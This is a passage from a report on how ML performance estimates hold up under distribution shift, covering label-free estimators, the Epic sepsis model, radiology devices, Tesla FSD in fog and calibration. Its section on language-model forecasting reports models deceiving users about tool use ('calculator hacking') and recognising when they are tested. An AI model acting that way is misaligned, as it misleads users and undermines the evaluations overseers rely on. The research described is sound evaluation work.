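Over 18 test settings, FRAP's accuracy estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for thresholded optimal transport, 8.5 for average thresholded confidence and 12.7 for the difference of confidences. The gaps between methods varied widely across settings. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, FRAP was off by 2.1 points and the best older method by 7.0. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and the difference of confidences by 2.0.

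Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, and the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than that of average thresholded confidence. Most of the improvement over that method therefore seems to come from the information in CLIP's probabilities, but the improvement is small.

FRAP did help with one shift on which earlier methods had failed. On what appear to be the same tests with new kinds of living things and objects, its error was 5.4 to 6.7 points, compared with 9.7 to 11.1 for average thresholded confidence. Thresholded optimal transport did about as well as FRAP on most of these tests. The study did not include Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert, where a second model's predictions should in principle be most useful. CLIP might also be too inaccurate on chest X-rays to help, and Li, Zhao and colleagues say the method's effectiveness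 depends on how well the foundation model generalises.

### Separate thresholds for medical images

Medical data often contain a few common conditions and many rare ones. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common condition and underconfident when they predict a rare one. MOVAL, a tool described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), therefore adjusts the confidences separately for each predicted answer.

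Suppose a network labels 900 validation pictures "mole", of which 95% are right, and 100 "melanoma", of which 60% are right, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A single confidence threshold that gives this total might accept 97% of the "mole" answers and 42% of the "melanoma" answers. At a new clinic, the network gives each answer half the time, with the same confidences as before. The single threshold predicts an accuracy of 69.5%. Separate thresholds for the two answers, which accept 95% and 60%, predict 77.5%, which is right if each answer is as trustworthy as it was in validation.

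Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a network on one set of skin-lesion images and estimated its accuracy on seven sets from elsewhere. Average thresholded confidence was off by 8.3 points with a single threshold and by 6.0 with separate thresholds. Averaging the estimates from three methods reduced the error to 3.9. They chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, so a hospital with a new task would first have to decide which methods to combine.

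MOVAL also estimates measures other than accuracy, but these estimates are much worse. Across three image-classification tasks, the combined method was off by 3.1 points for accuracy and 15.8 points for sensitivity, the share of cases of each condition that the network finds. A hospital could therefore get a good estimate of overall accuracy but a poor estimate of how many melanomas the network would miss.

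Of MOVAL's tests, the one most similar to the shifts on which earlier methods failed contained only the two rarest categories. Separate adjustment reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner, protocol or site. They advise users to make sure that the patients are similar and that doctors label conditions the same way. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample from the new site.

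### Separating population change from faulty data

An estimate can also go wrong because the tester misunderstood why the inputs changed. In the music-streaming example from Leest and colleagues, importance weighting failed when a software fault made active customers look inactive. The researchers also tried a different form of optimal transport, which matches new records to labelled old ones and keeps the old labels. This method had the opposite weakness, as its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 under the software fault but by 0.41 when customers' behaviour really changed.

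Their own approach, counterfactual model testing, handles the two causes separately. Engineers use the data system's records to find faults such as missing fields, failed table joins or out-of-date figures. They then reproduce those faults in old data with known answers. Next, they reweight the old data to match the new population, using only the variables that the faults have not affected. Finally, they run the model on the result and count its errors. This is a version of the altered-input experiment in which the alteration copies one that engineers have observed in use.

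When the streaming data had missing values, estimates of accuracy were off by 13.5 points assuming no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and about 3 with the combined approach. Across 12 public collections of tables, the errors were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7 points, respectively. But for the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate than the combined approach.

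Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified all of them. When they simulated four faults at once and left some unidentified, the errors were larger. They did not test images or the datasets on which the confidence methods had failed. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the estimates missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of customers who left almost doubled. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown.

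### How many labels an estimate is worth

Labelling a random sample of the new inputs also gives an estimate of accuracy, so it is useful to ask how large a sample would do equally well. With n labelled pictures and a true accuracy a, the average error of the sample's estimate is about

0.8 √(a(1 − a)/n).

If the true accuracy is 75%, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| Label-free estimate | Average error (points) | Random labels with the same average error |
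|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence, natural ImageNet variants | 2.2 | 250 |
| MOVAL, outside skin-lesion collections | 3.9 | 80 |
| FRAP, average of 18 settings | 6.5 | 28 |
| Average thresholded confidence, new kinds of living things | 14.5 | 6 |

Labelling a few dozen pictures would therefore often give an estimate as accurate as these methods do. That estimate also has a known margin of error, which doesn't depend on the kind of shift and shrinks as the tester labels more pictures. The label-free methods have no such margin, and collecting more unlabelled pictures doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong assumption.

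Label-free estimates are more valuable when labels are slow to arrive or require an expensive procedure. In the streaming example, the company has to wait 37 days to learn whether a customer has left. A hospital group could also run a label-free method at 50 sites and start labelling samples at the sites with the lowest predicted accuracy. It should still label some samples at the sites with high predicted accuracy, because most of these methods give a high estimate to a network that is confidently wrong.

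## What happened when systems were put to use

To check a forecast of how a system will perform in use, someone has to measure it again after release, in the same way as before. Such checks are rarely public. One of the best-documented cases is a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic records from Epic Systems. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company based its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and triggers an alert when the score is high.

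Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model found 33% of the sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At these rates, in 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 sepsis cases,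 it would flag just under 200 patients, about 23 of them correctly, and miss the other 47 cases.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

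Other hospitals mostly confirmed the low figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

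Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so Epic's reported range was about right, though slightly low for two of the four. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

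Even with an accurate forecast of the AUROC, a hospital still lacked several figures it needed. To find 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory at 37, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly at another. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so counting them as missed lowers the share the model found there to about 42%.

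### How much of the fall was distribution shift?

The first version's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.20 lower at Michigan than in Epic's own tests. The Michigan test differed in its patients, its definition of sepsis and its choice of which scores to count. Results for the second version show how much such choices can matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, is the source for the first three rows of the table. The last row is from Michigan.

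| What changed in the measurement | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis, from one for public-health surveillance to one for hospital quality reports | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Patients, from all encounters to those admitted through the emergency department | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Scores, from all of them to those before the first order for a lactate test | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Unit, from one result per encounter to one result per score | 0.82 | 0.72 |

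Each row compares the same model at the same hospitals, and each choice moves the AUROC by about 0.1. The second row is the easiest to explain. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily give most of those patients a low score. The third row matters because doctors order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. (That restriction probably also changed the mix of patients, since a related measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common, went up.)

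These effects can't simply be subtracted from the first version's fall, but they are large enough to account for much of it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had recognized the problem. Counting such late scores in a test would raise the AUROC, but they would do little to help patients.

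The first version's AUROC also varied between hospitals, from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems using the same definition of sepsis. But some hospitals have harder cases. Even after each had retrained the second version, its AUROC still varied by 0.10 and was lowest at the two specialist centres, where more cases began later in the stay. Retraining on local patients should remove much of the loss from learning on the wrong population, so most of the remaining variation is probably due to differences in difficulty. No published comparison separates these two causes for the first version.

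A hospital could have discovered the problem before switching on the alerts, whatever the cause. With 100 sepsis cases, it could measure an AUROC near 0.63 to within about 0.06, which is precise enough to distinguish it from Epic's lowest figure of 0.76. At the rate in the 2021 study, Michigan Medicine admits 100 sepsis patients in about 12 days. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version this way, hiding the scores from clinicians while the hospital group decided whether to use it.

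### Radiology and authorised devices

The sepsis model is only one product, and researchers may have studied it closely because it performed badly. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviews a broader sample of 86 algorithms whose developers had tested them both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. Performance was lower on the outside data for 70 of the 86 (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%.

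*Radiology artificial intelligence* reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on outside data, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% decline. Developers may have been less likely to publish disappointing results on outside data, in which case the true average fall is larger.

Both reviews compare scores from two sets of data, so the falls reflect differences in difficulty and labelling as well as distribution shift. Developers may also have tuned an algorithm to their own test data, which would inflate its score there. Nearly all of these studies used stored scans, and an algorithm might do better or worse in a working clinic. Still, the studies show that testing on scans from one other hospital would often reveal a fall in performance before release.

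It is often unclear whether companies run such tests. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, the summary reported no testing at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have tested more widely without saying so, and the count leaves out the many devices authorised since 2020. According to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), performance on data from other hospitals and scanners was still a major barrier to clinical use.

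### Driver assistance in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether that software works, after four crashes in reduced visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA then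 moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a required step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and the day after reporting it to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's published findings give no pre-release figure for FSD's performance in fog or glare, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far it fell. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency told Tesla to supply the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measurements such as fog density where they exist. This is close to a request for a degradation curve. The agency also asked how many examples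 of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data that Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and whether public statements about FSD are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

Those answers would help separate the possible causes. If the training data had few examples of glare, the crashes may partly reflect a subpopulation shift. If the glare hid the road from the cameras, more training pictures wouldn't have helped, although radar might have. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Even a correct alert can come too late, because a car at 60 miles an hour covers about 67 metres in the 2.5 seconds a driver might take to react.

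Tests on a track could have shown much of this in advance. Engineers can drive towards a dummy vehicle in artificial fog of measured density, or into a low sun, and record when FSD detects the dummy and when it warns the driver. Tesla may have run such tests, and the letter asks for any that it did.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions. Answers about detection distances and training data were still due in August. By late 2026 NHTSA had apparently neither closed the investigation nor sought a recall, so its only findings were the concerns it set out in March.

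### Forecasts for language models

One of the most direct comparisons of forecast and observed failure rates comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model rewrite the earlier model's last reply without seeing it. Automated graders counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders checked the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

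Most of the method's forecasts of misbehaviour rates in three GPT-5-series releases were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

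For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

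The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues then separated the effect of changed inputs from other causes, which is hardly ever possible in the medical and driving cases. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on those of the previous model, GPT-5.2. This splits the error into two factors:

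observed / forecast = (observed / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / forecast).

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it measures how far the test setup differs from the real service. The second measures distribution shift. Without the first factor, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the test setup must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the difference.

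This is encouraging for forecasting, because a developer can fix a test setup more easily than predict what users will do. But consecutive versions of ChatGPT have similar users. When the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A new product or ability could change the conversations much more.

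Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. When GPT-5.2 was shown transcripts of its own work, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. Its rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to its rate for real ones.

Some failures appear after release even if nothing changes except the number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) separates this effect of scale from distribution shift. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding the failure, while a million requests after release will produce about ten failures. The paper's method forecasts failures at the larger scale from a continuous measure of risk in a small test. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a simulation of a million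 conversations can miss very rare failures.

### Missing outcomes and selective reports

All these comparisons depend on someone recording the failures. In the sepsis studies, a case counts only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as sepsis-free. If the model also gave that patient a low score, the study counts that score as correct. Alerts can also distort the result. A doctor who sees one may order the tests and drugs that define a case, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

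Crash records have larger gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some crashes in reduced visibility may be missing from the records. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) concerns a separate audit of Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which the company said it had fixed.

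Even when a company reports a crash on time, outsiders may not be able to tell that driver assistance was involved. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal collision in New Jersey in August 2026. The police and the press said the driver had lost control, while Tesla's redacted report to NHTSA listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". A researcher counting such crashes from news reports would have left this one out, although the system being engaged doesn't mean it caused the crash.

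NHTSA also can't calculate a failure rate from a count of crashes alone. It has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with and without FSD, but to compare performance in fog and in clear air, it would need to know how many of those miles were in fog.

OpenAI can count failures more completely because it has the conversations. However, the study left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. The graders produced both the forecast and the observed rate, so a kind of deception that they can't recognise would be missing from both, and the forecast would look accurate. If a developer decides not to release a model, there is no observed rate, so nobody will find out if the forecast was much too high.

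## Using expected degradation as a measure of the model's own confidence

A certifier uses the measured fall in performance to decide whether a system can enter service. Lohn suggested that the system could use the same figure while it runs, to lower its confidence in its answer when it receives an unfamiliar input. This adjustment is needed because a network's confidence usually falls less than its accuracy on such inputs.

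### Why raw confidence stays too high

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two answers whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the first gets a probability of

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

A gap of 3.5 between the two scores gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 97%. During training, developers adjust the network until these probabilities fit the training pictures. This process doesn't control the gap for kinds of pictures missing from the training data, and the probabilities still add up to 1 even when every available answer is wrong.

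A common measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n answers fall in bin b. Suppose a runway network gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 97%, of which 90% are right, and 200 answers with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6 percentage points. A low ECE doesn't prove that the confidences are useful. This network is right 84% of the time overall, so if it reported 84% for every picture, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would never help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

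Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well several methods keep confidence accurate under shift in an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and damaged the test pictures in 16 ways at five strengths. With every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. In a simpler test, most networks trained on handwritten digits classified pictures of letters with high confidence.

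One of the methods, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number T, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With T = 1.6, the 97% above becomes 90%. The same T applies to every picture, so if fog lowers the network's accuracy to 70% but leaves the gap between the scores unchanged, its confidence stays at 90%. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on undamaged pictures and for small shifts, but that its calibration error rose significantly as the shift grew. On advertising data in which they had scrambled some of the categories, it gave worse probabilities than no correction.

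Ensembles performed best under shift on most of the datasets. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. When the copies disagree about an unfamiliar picture, the averaged prediction becomes less confident. Ovadia and colleagues used ten copies but found that five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under strong shifts than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from their size. The ensembles' calibration also got worse, though, as the shift grew.

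Newer image classifiers still have trouble flagging unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, including vision transformers, on pictures from other categories. They set thresholds on confidence and similar scores so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures passed too.

### Language models' stated confidence

Users can ask a language model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more text, because training teaches a model how people express confidence but not how often such statements are correct. It adds that even when a model's self-assessments are informative on familiar data, they get worse under distribution shift. However, the paper argues for a different kind of model, and recent tests have had more mixed results.

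The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercially available models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. They used the Brier score,

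B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access, scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. This doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and on how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has no calibration error, yet it scores 0.21. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was miscalibrated. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely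 overconfident about spatial puzzles and recalling particular words from books.

Fifty of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. The better models tended to give a confidence of 25%, which is the right level for someone with no information. They were right more often than that, so the questions seem to have been easier to guess than intended.

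This is encouraging, but the model obviously can't know the answer to a question about a kiosk. An unfamiliar input to a safety-critical system may look ordinary, so the overconfidence on hard tasks is probably more relevant. Neither study measured how far its questions were from the models' training data, which outsiders usually can't see. The models in *ConfidenceBench* are also older than today's best, which may be better calibrated.

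### Turning measured errors into a confidence

Lohn doesn't describe a procedure for lowering a machine's confidence, but one follows naturally from the grades of departure that Lohn proposed for certification:

1. Before deployment, testers measure the model's error rate eᵢ on inputs from each grade.
2. While the system runs, a detector scores how far each input is from the training data, and the system turns that score into a probability for each grade.
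3. The system averages the measured error rates, using those probabilities as weights.

In symbols,

expected error = Σ P(grade i | score) · eᵢ.

Suppose the testers measured error rates of 4% on familiar pictures, 12% on near ones and 40% on far ones. A new picture arrives, and its score gives these grades probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected error is

0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% + 0.1 × 40% = 10%.

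The network's raw confidence in its answer is 97%, which implies an error of 3%, but the system should report 90%. The far grade contributes the most to the expected error, even though it is the least likely of the three.

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. The system needs to know how common each grade is in use and how often pictures of each grade get a score like this one:

| Grade | Share of pictures in use | Share of the grade with such a score | Product | Probability of the grade |
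|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 2% | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Near | 9% | 10% | 0.009 | 0.3 |
| Far | 1% | 30% | 0.003 | 0.1 |

Testers can measure the third column before deployment, but the second depends on where the system operates. If the airline moves to a route where 10% of pictures are far and 81% are familiar, the same picture with the same score has an expected error of about 25%. A system that kept using the old frequencies would still report 10%.

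The formula also gives the same result for every picture with the same distance score, whether the network's raw confidence is 97% or 55%. Testers could avoid this by measuring the error rate for each combination of grade and confidence. They might find, for example, that answers given with 97% confidence are wrong 1% of the time on familiar pictures and 25% on far ones. But three grades and ten confidence bands make 30 combinations, and each needs enough labelled pictures to estimate its error rate.

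*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a similar method for groups of inputs, developed by Aslansefat and colleagues. It uses a statistical distance to monitor a component's estimated accuracy and raises an alert when the deviation exceeds a set limit.

### Acting on the estimate

A car with a realistic estimate of its camera's errors can rely more on other sensors, and Lohn mentions radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Suppose the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 54 metres and the radar puts it at 50. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average weights each sensor in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If σ in clear air is 1 metre for the camera and 2 metres for the radar, the camera gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 53.2 metres. If tests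 showed that fog raises the camera's σ to 4 metres, its weight would drop to 20% and the estimate would become 50.8 metres.

Without the measured figure, the car could only trust the camera as usual or ignore it. But a second sensor helps less if the same conditions affect it, as when fog also scatters a lidar's light. Lohn also points out that the more often one component gives up control, the more the system depends on the others.

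The car can also slow down. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter and gives the camera time to take more pictures. Calling a person is useful only if that person can take over in time.

When none of these options is available, a better estimate can still change which action is best. Suppose the network reports that the road is clear, and the car can either stay on course or brake hard. Staying on course when something is in the way does 20 times as much harm as braking for nothing, so braking does less harm on average if the chance of an error is above about 5%. The car would stay on course with the raw estimate of 3% but brake with the corrected estimate of 10%.

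Knowing the expected error doesn't make the network more accurate in fog, however. If the expected error stays at 10% for an hour, the car can't brake hard for every image, and the passenger may be asleep and unable to take over. The designers then need a more reliable model or sensor, or a rule that keeps the car off foggy roads.

### Whether distance from the training data predicts error

The procedure depends on the detector that scores each input. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong things, because neither uncertainty in the network's output nor unusual internal features show that an input came from a different population.

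Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so networks are unsure about them even though they come from the same population as the training data. To test detectors that use a network's features to spot unfamiliar pictures, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it wouldn't have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. Even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups completely, so the features lacked some of the information that any detector relying on them would need. For the largest model they tried, which was trained on pictures from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was still below 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

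They also looked at several proposed remedies:

- Teaching a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar ones by over 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" category helped only with inputs that resembled the examples used to train it.
- Ensembles and related methods measure how uncertain the training data leave the network's parameters. With more familiar data this uncertainty shrinks, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar.

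Failing to notice a shift is harmless if the model handles the new inputs well, so this argument matters less when the goal is only to estimate the model's chance of error. The more serious problem is an input that the network treats as familiar but is certain to misclassify, like the dogs shown to a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The procedure would give such a picture the low error rate of the familiar grade.

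*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* tested whether an image's distance from the training data predicts accuracy. The researchers trained 50 networks of the same design to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with a lot of artificial noise. Their detector flagged an image as unfamiliar if the distance between its features and those of the nearest training example exceeded a threshold, which about 1% of ordinary images exceed. Across the 50 networks, the share of images judged familiar correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of four datasets. That dataset consisted of real radar images, and the correlation was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy.

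The study gives detailed counts for four of the networks, enough to try the procedure with just two grades, familiar and unfamiliar. The predictions below use the error rates the study measured for each grade on noisy simulated images like the training data.

| Network | Clean simulated images: predicted error (%) | Actual error (%) | Real images: predicted error (%) | Actual error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
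| A | 12.8 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 31.0 |
| B | 28.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 20.1 |
| C | 12.5 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 18.9 |
| D | 23.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 12.8 |

For every network, the procedure predicts more errors on the clean simulated images than on the real ones, but the networks made more errors on the real ones. Removing the noise made the simulated images look less like the training data to the detector than the real images did, but it also made them easier to classify. The error rates for the unfamiliar grade come from only 130 to 164 images per network, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

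Distance was more informative within the real images. Network A was right about 76% of the images it scored as familiar and 52% of those it scored as unfamiliar, and the other three networks showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. So a distance score may help rank images taken under similar conditions, even when it can't show which conditions are harder.

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, found a similar split between detecting unfamiliar pictures and predicting accuracy. They trained a network on computer-generated street scenes at dawn and added a part that redraws each picture from the network's features. Redrawing usually worked less well in other conditions, such as rain, snow or night. The redrawing errors for single pictures overlapped too much to classify them reliably, but average errors over 50 pictures separated dawn perfectly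 from all the other conditions. Yet the redrawing error alone couldn't predict the network's accuracy. Among the unfamiliar pictures, accuracy fell slightly as redrawing improved.

That dataset has five pictures a second, so averaging 50 of them takes ten seconds, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 270 metres. This delay is short enough for a gradual change of weather but too long for the entrance to a dark tunnel.

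### How training changes the detector

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether more accurate networks are also better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ImageNet networks that had the same design but different training methods, using eight collections of unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of the standard network (76%), then declined slightly as more advanced training raised accuracy further.

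No detector was best for every network. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in the results, more than either the network or the detector alone. If a manufacturer retrains a certified network with a new method, it therefore has to retest the detector, even if the new network is more accurate.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured whether detectors can spot the network's own mistakes on familiar pictures. The table gives average AUROCs.

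| Detector | Rightly classified pictures against unfamiliar ones | Wrongly classified pictures against unfamiliar ones | Right answers against wrong ones, familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM (statistics from many layers) | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM recognised unfamiliar pictures equally well whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly, but it was useless for finding mistakes among the familiar ones. Raw confidence found those mistakes fairly well but often confused misclassified familiar pictures with unfamiliar ones. This supports using both in the procedure, with a detector like GRAM to assign the grade and raw confidence to separate safer from riskier answers within each grade. The unfamiliar pictures in this study mostly showed new categories,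 so the results may not apply to changes such as fog or a new camera.

### The case for keeping detectors

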